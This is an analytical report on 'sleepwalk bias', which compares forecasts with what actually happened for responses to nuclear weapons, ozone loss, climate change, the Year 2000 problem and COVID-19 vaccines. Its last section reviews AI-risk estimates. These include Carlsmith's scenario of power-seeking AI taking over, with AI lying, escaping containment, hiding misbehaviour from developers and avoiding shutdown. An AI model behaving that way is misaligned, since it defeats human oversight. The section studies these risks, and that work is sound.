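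Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than ten months after Tedros spoke. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed on 11 December, according to *An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations*. Chinese and Russian authorities had allowed some use of their own vaccines in the summer, before large trials had shown whether they worked.

Several groups published probabilities or dates for a COVID-19 vaccine during 2020, which makes this the best-documented response forecast of the five cases. *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2020) reported Good Judgment's figures. *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2021) combined the forecasts of vaccine specialists with those of top-ranked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting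 website. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 28 vaccine experts. *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* (Kahn, 2020) collected odds from prediction markets. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), written for the Center for Global Development, a research institute, used interviews with 16 experts in a simulation.

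| Forecast | Event | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, 25 May 2020 | Doses for 25 million people distributed in the US | 9 per cent by the end of March 2021 | Early February 2021 |
| McAndrew and colleagues, June 2020 | A vaccine shows at least 70 per cent efficacy | Median of August 2021, with 12 per cent by 10 December 2020 | By 10 December 2020 |
| Kane and colleagues, June to July 2020 | Vaccine available to the general public in the US or Canada | September or October 2021 | April 2021 in the US |
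| Hypermind (a prediction market), 15 July 2020 | FDA approval during 2020 | Just under one in three | Emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020 |
| McDonnell and colleagues, October 2020 | Full or conditional approval by a strict regulator | 50 per cent by the end of April 2021 | 21 December 2020, in the European Union |

All of these central forecasts were too late. Metaculus users answering *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus* were also too late, expecting 10 million people to have had a vaccine by September 2021, when it happened on 30 January that year. Under the squared-error rule used for the climate bill, Good Judgment's 9 per cent forecast scores 0.83, more than three times the error of a 50 per cent forecast. The superforecasters were correcting themselves quickly, though. In the week to 25 May, they cut the probability that a vaccine wouldn't be widely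 available until April 2022 or later from just over 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

The experts surveyed by Kane and colleagues also estimated the soonest plausible date for a vaccine, which was June 2021 on average, according to Carnegie Mellon University. American states had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021. The public's answers varied widely, and 43 per cent of the Americans expected a vaccine before the experts' soonest date. Many of them were presumably guessing, since some thought a vaccine already existed.

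Some of the apparent error depends on how "approval" is defined. The FDA gave the Pfizer vaccine full approval only on 23 August 2021, and until then Americans received it under an emergency authorisation. Forecasters who took "approval" to mean full approval weren't far wrong about the date. McAndrew and colleagues report that their panel forecast the date of FDA approval accurately. The distinction doesn't explain the errors in forecasts of efficacy, numbers of doses or availability to the public, which don't depend on the type of approval.

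The few forecasts that came true were mostly from people with a reason to be hopeful. In May 2020 President Trump said he was confident of a vaccine by the end of the year. Pictet, a Swiss asset manager, told clients in June that the chance was 80 per cent. Kahn compared that figure with the markets and concluded that professional investors such as Pictet were probably wrong. This was reasonable on the evidence, since the markets had no product or election to promote. McDonnell's group distrusted forecasts from governments and vaccine companies for the same reason. AstraZeneca, for example, had said it could deliver hundreds of millions of doses from the end of September, which was much too early. Discounting official optimism was a good rule, but it failed this time, as it had with the Year 2000 repairs.

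### Why the vaccine came early

Past failure rates were one reason for pessimism. The August 2020 review reported that 30 per cent of drugs and vaccines fail in the first phase of human trials, 69 per cent of the rest in the second, 42 per cent of those left in the third, and that regulators turn down 15 per cent of the survivors. A vaccine entering trials would therefore have a chance of

0.70 × 0.31 × 0.58 × 0.85 = 11 per cent

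By early July 2020, eleven candidate vaccines were in phase 1 trials, eight in phase 2 and three in phase 3. If each had the usual odds for its stage and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 99 per cent. The outcomes weren't independent, because most of the vaccines targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus and could have failed for the same reason. Even so, the failure rates that gave strong reason to doubt any particular vaccine gave only weak reason to doubt that at least one would succeed, and the main uncertainty was how long that would take.

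Scientists had a head start on a COVID-19 vaccine that the timelines of older vaccines didn't reflect. After outbreaks of the related diseases SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, researchers worked out which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Companies had also spent years developing vaccines made from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, so they could design a new vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence alone. Chinese scientists published the sequence in January 2020, and Moderna, an American company, gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March.

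Governments then removed the financial reasons for going slowly. A company normally finishes one phase of trials before paying for the next, and doesn't build a production line until it knows the product works. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, which spent billions of dollars on overlapping trials and on manufacturing doses that might have had to be thrown away. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators in Europe and the United States reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. Forecasters in May had little evidence of how large this institutional response would be.

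The pandemic itself also sped up the trials. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. By mid-November 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and 8 in the vaccinated group, so

efficacy = 1 − (8 ÷ 162) = 95 per cent

A vaccine efficacy trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease. If half as much virus had been circulating, the researchers would have waited roughly twice as long for the same number of cases. The failure to contain the virus in the summer and autumn of 2020 therefore brought the vaccine forward by weeks or months.

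Finally, the vaccine was easier to make than most experts had feared. McAndrew's panel had expected a vaccine with emergency authorisation to be about 50 per cent effective, and Kane's group of experts had given a 40 per cent chance that the first large trial would find no benefit. Money did not guarantee a good result. CureVac, a German company that also used messenger RNA, reported an efficacy of only 48 per cent in 2021, and the American drug company Merck abandoned both of its candidates. The forecasters were therefore wrong partly about biology. They underestimated institutions insofar as they didn't foresee governments backing so many candidates at once, which made it likely that one would work.

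### Doses and deaths

Forecasts of vaccine production and rollout erred in both directions. In October 2020 McDonnell and colleagues estimated that manufacturers would probably need more than a year to make enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021, two months after the first authorisation, health workers had given over 100 million doses, enough for two for each member of medical staff, though most went to other people. American officials, by contrast, planned to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 but reached only about 3 million.

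COVAX, a scheme run by the WHO and its partners to supply vaccines fairly to all countries, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich governments had bought most of the early supply for themselves. The WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021, most of them in 2021, when vaccines already existed.

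Most of the experts McDonnell's group interviewed expected that the first vaccines wouldn't end the pandemic on their own, and they were largely right. The vaccines reduced severe illness much more reliably than they prevented transmission, and protection faded. The number of lives they saved is uncertain. A team at Imperial College estimated in 2022 that vaccination had prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year, while John Ioannidis and colleagues in 2025 put the figure at about 2.5 million up to 2024. Even the lower estimate would make vaccination one of the larger successes in the history of public health. Forecasters in mid-2020 underestimated how soon vaccines would arrive and probably how much they would help. The organisers of COVAX expected governments to share them more evenly than they did.

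### The pandemic agreement

In March 2021 the leaders of more than twenty countries called for a pandemic treaty and compared the moment with the founding of the international institutions after the Second World War. That December the WHO's members agreed to negotiate one by May 2024. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025, a year after the deadline. The United States took no part, because President Trump had announced in January that it would leave the WHO.

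The agreement is weaker than either supporters or opponents had predicted. Some opponents, especially in the United States and Britain, had warned that the WHO would gain the power to impose lockdowns and vaccination on member countries. The agreement states that it gives the WHO no such power. Supporters had hoped for firm obligations to share vaccines, but negotiators left the most important of these to an annex they hadn't yet written.

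The annex covers pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their output available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries want these benefits guaranteed before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries want quick access without heavy obligations.

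Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, and in July the members agreed that they needed more talks, according to WHO (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September meeting ended without consensus on several basic points, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and the role of laboratories and sequence databases. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, but one of the agreement's architects warned that month against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

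The latest round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026. Brazil's ambassador described considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO's member states now aim to submit the annex to their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

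Countries can't sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it. So nearly seven years after the outbreak, it doesn't yet bind any country. Those who predicted in 2021 that governments would adopt a treaty were right, but they expected it too soon, and the main question about how strict it will be is still open. The new date of May 2027 deserves some scepticism, because the WHO had also reported progress in July, two months after its members missed the last deadline. The members did agree on a more modest reform in 2024, when they amended the existing International Health Regulations, and those changes took effect for most countries in September 2025.

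## Did forecasters systematically expect too little or too much?

Forecasters expected too little of institutions more often than too much, but this is clear only for technical work such as repairs, vaccines and clean energy. For treaties and laws, the errors are split almost evenly. Most forecasters thought a COVID-19 vaccine would take longer than it did, while governments expected to finish a pandemic treaty sooner than they have. Most of the other cases also contain errors in both directions.

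### The five cases compared

In this table, "underestimated" means that institutions did more than forecasters expected or, for timing, acted sooner. Three cases have more than one row to separate forecasts about treaties and laws from forecasts about technical work.

| Response | Occurrence | Timing | Stringency | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: treaty and controls | Underestimated | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Underestimated |
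| Ozone: treaty | Underestimated | Underestimated | Underestimated | Overestimated |
| Ozone: substitutes | About right | About right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Climate: treaties and laws | Overestimated | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Climate: solar power and batteries | Cannot be scored | Underestimated | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Year 2000: repairs | About right | Underestimated | Underestimated | Cannot be scored |
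| COVID-19: restrictions | About right | Cannot be scored | Underestimated | Cannot be scored |
| COVID-19: vaccines | About right | Underestimated | Cannot be scored | Underestimated |
| COVID-19: pandemic treaty | About right | Overestimated | Overestimated | Cannot be scored |

Of the 21 entries that can be scored, 11 are underestimates, 4 are overestimates and 6 are about right. Several of these classifications are debatable.

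**Nuclear weapons.** Under occurrence, Hedley Bull in 1961 and American analysts in 1966 gave reasons to doubt that governments would agree on the kind of treaty they signed in 1968. Their doubts are better evidence than the hopes of 1946, which would support "overestimated" but are known only from a plan and a general mood. Under effect, the CIA saw no hope of preventing the spread in its 1975 study. This counts for more than the 1966 analysts' excessive faith in inspections, because inspections were only one part of the response. The table leaves out the famous forecasts of twenty or so nuclear states because they were conditional warnings or were wrong mainly about the danger rather than the response.

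**Ozone.** The entry under occurrence is an underestimate because the EPA assumed that about a third of developing countries' CFC use would stay outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. White House staff correctly expected a treaty four months before the signing, so a reader who counts only the treaty itself can change the entry to "about right", which makes the totals 10 underestimates and 4 overestimates. The one overestimate for ozone is Lee Thomas's belief that halving CFC use would protect the ozone layer.

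**Climate change.** The row on treaties and laws contains few predictions because the best-known targets expressed what people wanted, and few of those people recorded what they expected. The main dated predictions are traders' odds on an American cap-and-trade law and the hopes for Copenhagen implied by carbon prices. Both ended in disappointment, but two disappointments at roughly even odds or less are weak evidence that forecasters expected too much, so this overestimate has the least support of the four. The entry for solar power and batteries would stand even without the International Energy Agency's capacity figures, which assumed no new policies, because modellers' cost projections were also far too pessimistic.

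**The Year 2000 problem.** Congressman Horn and his committee made both underestimates. The officials responsible for the repairs predicted them much more accurately, and their forecasts would count as "about right". Stringency here means the share of important systems that agencies repaired, which exceeded Horn's projection even on the harshest reading of the agencies' figures.

**COVID-19.** The preparedness index ranked countries against each other, so it can't be judged too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. If it placed the United States too high, it must have placed some other countries too low. Some forecasts of how many vaccine doses people would get were too high, and others were too low. Supporters and opponents of the pandemic treaty both expected stronger obligations than the text contains, although negotiators could still add some in the unfinished annex.

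### How well sleepwalk bias holds up

If forecasters were equally likely to underestimate or overestimate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because entries in the same row often come from the same people making the same mistake. Underestimates outnumber overestimates in four of the five cases, and climate change has one of each. The cases are also far from a random sample, because all five are famous dangers.

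The type of response makes a larger difference:

| Type of response | Underestimated | About right | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs, substitutes, clean energy and vaccines | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Treaties and laws | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Emergency restrictions | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the five underestimates for treaties and laws come from the ozone treaty. Without it there are two underestimates and three overestimates, so forecasts of international agreements show little sign of sleepwalk bias. The bias looks real for technical work, though the first row would no longer contain a zero if each forecast of vaccine supply were counted separately.

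There are plausible reasons for the difference. A treaty needs the consent of governments that expect to lose from it, and a single large country can weaken or block it. Technical work can succeed even if most attempts fail, as the vaccine trials showed, and companies often profit from it. Forecasters who judge a technical response by a single attempt's chance of success are likely to be too pessimistic.

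Schubert later guessed, in his post on sleepwalk bias, that people expect too little action on easy problems and sometimes too much on hard ones. The table seems to fit this, with underestimates for vaccines and overestimates for climate laws, but accurate forecasters would produce the same pattern. If half of all proposed treaties succeed and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, the right forecast for each is 50 per cent. In hindsight, that forecast will seem too pessimistic for every treaty that succeeded and too optimistic for every one that failed.

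A fair test has to sort the cases by what people could see beforehand. Free-riding was visible in the climate talks, and so was the dispute between rich and poor countries over the pandemic treaty, yet forecasters or negotiators were too hopeful about both. These two cases support Schubert, but free-riding and conflicts of interest were just as visible in the ozone talks and in efforts to limit nuclear weapons, where forecasters were too gloomy. Ozone differed most clearly in that substitutes were easy to find, which nobody could have known for certain in 1980.

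### Who was forecasting, how far ahead, and why

Officials tended to be optimistic about the responses they were responsible for. They were right about the Year 2000 repairs and closer than most outside experts on vaccines, but wrong about COVAX, the first month of American vaccinations and the deadline for the pandemic treaty. Their optimism isn't very informative, because they would probably have expressed it whether or not it was justified. Forecasts by officials whose job was to assess other people's actions are more useful. The White House staff who described the likely ozone treaty in May 1987 got most of it right, and American intelligence agencies did well on nuclear weapons from 1960.

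Independent experts made many of the underestimates, including those on vaccines and the cost of solar power. They were also more pessimistic than the agencies about nuclear weapons, though mostly about the danger. They often knew less than officials about what governments were planning or willing to spend.

Companies' forecasts mostly followed their interests. Firms facing regulation predicted high costs, AstraZeneca promised vaccine doses too soon, and Gartner predicted an enormous bill for Year 2000 repairs. Campaigners left few dated predictions of what governments would do, because they mostly wrote about what governments should do. Donella Meadows's doubts about the ozone treaty in 1987 come close, but one example is not enough to say much about campaigners as a group.

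Short-range forecasts were generally better. White House staff made their forecast four months before the ozone treaty, and Good Judgment's superforecasters usually made theirs a few months before the reopenings they predicted so well. But the nuclear estimates of the 1960s were fairly accurate even though they mostly looked ten years ahead. How far ahead forecasters looked may have affected the direction of their errors more than their accuracy. Traders and negotiators were too hopeful about finishing a particular law or treaty within one to three years, while analysts looking decades ahead underestimated how much further governments and companies would go after a first step on CFCs or solar power. The vaccine forecasts don't fit this pattern, because they covered about a year and were too pessimistic.

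The table leaves out four warnings and baselines: Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear states, the EPA's seven billion kilograms of CFCs and halons, the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5, and the 510,000 British deaths that Ferguson's team projected if nobody responded to COVID-19. Each described a world without some or all of the response. Counting them as predictions would add four large misses, all of which make forecasters look too pessimistic, so much of sleepwalk bias's reputation probably comes from misread warnings and baselines.

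Schubert named this confusion as one cause of the bias. The confusion can also lead people to give policy too much credit, for example, when carbon emissions stayed below the baselines mainly because of slower economic growth.

### Pace, capability and past success

The other cause Schubert gives is the habit of extending trends. Horn's Year 2000 projections are the clearest example, but for solar power, extending the past cost trend would have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Forecasters therefore have to choose which trend to extend. Horn used the number of tasks completed, which is a poor choice when most of the work finishes near the deadline.

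Another recurring mistake was to assume that countries would do whatever they could. The online appendix to Miller's study of American nuclear estimates names seven countries that the analysts wrongly credited with nuclear ambitions at least twice in the 1950s: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. The analysts were also overconfident in 1957 and 1958. In those years they made 14 assessments that Miller codes as certain that something would happen, and only 6 came true. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 such assessments came true.

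The change shows in their reasoning about West Germany, where by 1960 and 1961 they were considering what the government wanted and what might stop it. They weighed German doubts about American protection against the likely Soviet reaction and opposition at home, and they saw that German leaders would prefer to share nuclear weapons under American control. But they gave too much weight to West Germany's treaty promises and overlooked American opposition until 1963.

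People who assume that governments will do whatever they are able to do will overestimate both the danger from a country that might build a bomb and the response of a government that might contain an epidemic. Politicians made the second mistake when they assumed that a high score on the COVID-19 preparedness index guaranteed good results.

A success can also mislead people into repeating its method without checking closely enough whether the next problem is similar. Diplomats copied the procedure of the ozone talks for climate change, but cheap substitutes for fossil fuels took decades to arrive, and far more of the economy depended on those fuels than on CFCs. Harrington and colleagues recall that in the 1880s, French engineers fresh from their success at Suez badly underestimated the difficulty of digging a canal through Panama, and the attempt ended in disaster.

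### Do people overestimate the cost of acting?

Inflated cost estimates can lead forecasters to expect too little action. The five cases contain only a few such estimates, so we need a larger sample to tell whether people usually exaggerate costs.

Harrington and colleagues, three economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, compared predicted and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. They counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 per cent of it or inside the analysts' own error range. Their best-known result is that 12 estimates were too high and 6 too low. The paper's summary describes this as a finding about total costs, but the detailed results give those numbers for the cost of each unit of pollution reduced:

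| | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of pollution reduced | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Amount of pollution reduced | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The economists give five explanations for the high estimates:

- Companies found cheaper methods than regulators expected. Analysts assumed that the equipment power stations used to clean sulphur dioxide from their smoke would remove 80 to 85 per cent of the gas, but it typically removed about 95 per cent.
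- Regulators misjudged how much pollution there was to cut, or how many companies would obey.
- Agencies often softened a rule at the last minute without updating the cost estimate.
- Some agencies deliberately estimated the highest likely cost, because a low figure could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court.
- Companies complained about estimates that were too low but had no reason to correct ones that were too high.

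Some of the cheaper methods were very simple. When American regulators were considering a limit on a toxic chemical in beef, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy only three.

The second, less encouraging explanation, from Harrington and his colleagues, is that a rule can cost less because it achieves less. A rule on coke ovens cost industry much less than expected mainly because many companies didn't fully comply with it. Regulators were more than twice as likely to overestimate the pollution a rule would remove as to underestimate it, though this was sometimes because there was less pollution to begin with. Thomas's mistake about the ozone treaty was therefore not unusual.

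The findings also don't apply to everything governments do. The economists point out that governments usually underestimate the cost of their own projects, such as weapons and railways, and they are puzzled that new technology doesn't produce the same unexpected savings there. Year 2000 repairs fit this pattern, since federal agencies were fixing their own computers and officials badly underestimated the cost.

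R. David Simpson, an economist at the EPA, later argued in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) that counts of high and low estimates can't establish bias. He points out that costs are probably skewed, with many rules turning out fairly cheap and a few extremely expensive, so an analyst who correctly estimates the average will be too high most of the time. In one of his examples, total cost is the cost per factory multiplied by the number of factories, and each of the two is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale. The average total is 0.25, but the actual total will be lower than that about 60 per cent of the time.

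Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost is no better. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and an analyst predicts 100, which is right on average. The predicted cost is either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so

average ratio = ½ × (100 ÷ 50) + ½ × (100 ÷ 150) = 1.33

An unbiased analyst therefore appears to overestimate costs by a third.

Simpson's first argument plausibly explains the count of 12 to 6. If about 60 per cent of an unbiased analyst's misses were too high, at least 12 of 18 misses would be too high more than a third of the time. The argument explains the count for total costs less well. At least 12 of 14 misses would be too high only about 4 per cent of the time, though that chance would be higher if real costs are more skewed than in the example.

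Simpson also ran a better test on 18 rules for which he could find usable figures, 7 of them from Harrington and his colleagues. If estimates are unbiased, plotting them against actual costs should give a line with a slope of 1 that passes through zero. The slope was 0.95 and the line passed close to zero, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. But a test on 18 rules chosen for convenience might miss a moderate bias, and Simpson's employer had produced some of the estimates that critics complained about. His stronger finding is that individual estimates were very inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times it.

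The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for industry's cost estimates than for the government's. In a 1997 study that Simpson summarises, Hart Hodges looked at 12 environmental and safety rules, mostly using industry's figures. The estimates were too high for all 12, and more than double the actual cost for 11. A 2005 White House budget office review of government estimates found that 16 were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right.

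Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, warn that retrospective cost reviews often reuse the same few studies and measure actual costs only roughly. They examined 28 published studies of 13 major EPA rules, looking mainly at how companies complied. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, companies did something substantially different from what the agency had expected. Surprises such as electronics firms giving up CFCs without using a replacement chemical therefore seem fairly normal. Forecasters can often predict that companies will respond to a rule but not how, so a cost estimate that assumes one particular method of compliance should have wide error bars.

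### How much confidence forecasters deserve

Studies of intelligence forecasts are much larger, but they cover international affairs in general, so they are better evidence about forecasters' confidence than about whether people expect too little of institutions.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011, most with a time limit of a year or less. The analysts put 94 per cent of them on the right side of even odds. Their average squared error was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent. If anything, they were too cautious. When they called something 75 per cent likely, for example, they would have been closer to the truth with 90. Making all their probabilities similarly more extreme would have cut the average gap between stated probabilities and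 actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. A follow-up with more forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), also found good accuracy and too little confidence.

The analysts' record was the same for forecasts of less than six months and those of six months to a year, but these periods are too short to show how well analysts forecast treaties that take a decade. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, though including them made the results only slightly worse.

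Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found nearly the opposite in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they said a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average squared error was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to every question.

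The Canadian analysts wrote forecasts for official reports on a region they studied full-time, while the officials quickly answered 30 to 40 survey questions, mostly about current facts. Only about 2,500 of the officials' answers were forecasts. Friedman acknowledges that the survey captures first impressions, though the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their answers about facts. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored better than those who didn't (0.274 versus 0.291, where lower is better).

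The right correction therefore depends on who made the forecast and how. A specialist's probability in a written assessment may need to move further from 50 per cent, while a senior official's quick opinion should probably move closer to it. Public statements about how governments will respond to a danger are often more like the official's quick opinion than the specialist's assessment.

Friedman found that people tend to give too high a probability to whichever statement they are asked about. He gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, some estimated the probability that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the probability that Boko Haram had killed more. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110.

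If that tendency extends to dangers and responses, people will overestimate the chance of a disaster when asked whether it will happen, and the chance of prevention when asked whether governments will prevent it. The first answer would look like sleepwalk bias and the second like its opposite, even if both came from the same person. None of these studies tested this on forecasts of institutional responses, and a bias of ten points is too small to explain a forecast like Good Judgment's 9 per cent for early vaccine distribution. But it would be easy to test by asking half of a group about the disaster and the other half about the response.

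## What AI risk estimates assume about society's response

A single probability of AI catastrophe doesn't show what the forecaster expects governments and companies to do about the danger. One of the best-known estimates is more informative because Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, split it into six steps. The response of governments and companies matters most in the fourth and fifth steps.

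### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from almost all of humanity by 2070. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research, carry out plans of their own, and understand how to gain power. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

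| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
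| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent but gave only the new total, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried about the technology or about society's response.

At step 4 he gave a 35 per cent chance that the world avoids trillion-dollar damage. He reasoned that people might respond adequately to smaller failures, that the systems might be too limited to do so much harm, and that companies and governments would have strong incentives to avoid such an expensive mistake. At step 5 he gave a 60 per cent chance that the damage stops short of a complete loss of human power, partly because the world might respond effectively by then.

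If steps 4 and 5 were certain, the total would be about 20 per cent, so together they reduce the estimate by roughly three quarters. This is only a rough measure of the institutional response, because part of the reduction comes from the systems' own limits, and Carlsmith also expected regulation and liability to help at step 3. Still, the total depends heavily on these two numbers. With the other four unchanged, it would be 0.8 per cent if steps 4 and 5 were each 20 per cent, and 16 per cent if they were each 90 per cent.

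Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots, such as AI systems that lie to people or break out of a contained environment while they are still weak enough to stop. He thought these could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even worldwide bans. He also gave reasons why they might not be enough:

- A repair may hide the problem. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect.
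- More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch. Failures may then become rarer while the danger grows, and developers may think they have solved the problem.
- Some companies or governments will carry on regardless, which puts pressure on more cautious competitors to do the same.

Carlsmith used a few historical comparisons. Climate change made him pessimistic, because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions were still rising when he wrote. He found some hope in nuclear power, human cloning and nuclear weapons, because they had spread less than he thought he would have expected in 1950. The nuclear weapons comparison is weaker than it looks, because many countries had little wish for a bomb, whereas Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build advanced AI at 80 per cent.

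### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

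These were all-things-considered predictions, and the teams' written arguments show that participants thought about society's response. Some expected laws and technical safeguards to develop if AI became dangerous. Others thought companies would put profit first, or that the threat would seem too strange for people to take seriously. One team noted a tendency to underestimate "defense" in uncertain situations without a base rate, which is close to Schubert's sleepwalk bias.

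The organisers didn't ask how likely a successful response was, so the results can't show how much of the gap between superforecasters and experts comes from disagreement about this. In a survey after the tournament, they tested the effect of faster technology by asking participants to assume that AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction risk from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, which leaves most of it unexplained.

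### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

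Participants also forecast events that might happen by 2030, and said how high the risk of catastrophe would be if each event happened. The researchers calculated the risk if it didn't. These are the group medians for five events related to the response:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
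|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 50% | 18% / 28% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% / 22% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| AI kills large, increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.10% |

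The sceptics expected society to respond well once AI showed early signs of harming people. One of them complained that AI experts underrated the value of "very good but not perfect guardrails". But the sceptics were not consistently more confident than the concerned group that governments would legislate. They thought an American testing requirement unlikely, while the concerned group thought it very likely but expected it to make no difference. The concerned group thought a pause would more than halve the risk, but put the chance of a pause at only 5 per cent.

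The two groups also interpreted deadly warning shots differently. The sceptics would raise their estimate thirteenfold, because such events would show that AI was more dangerous and less well controlled than they had believed. The concerned group would lower theirs slightly, perhaps because they expected people to react. However, when the same group had only about ten minutes to consider a similar question, they gave a higher median estimate, 37 per cent, for the case where the events happened, so the lower figure may be unreliable.

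The regulation figures don't measure what regulation would achieve, either. Rosenberg and his co-authors point out that a government might pass a law because AI had begun to do alarming things. News of the law would then be a sign of greater danger, even if the law reduced that danger.

By the researchers' measure, learning in 2030 whether the regulation had happened would remove only 0.05 per cent of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would remove about 5 per cent. That question was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, so it concerned the danger more than society's response.

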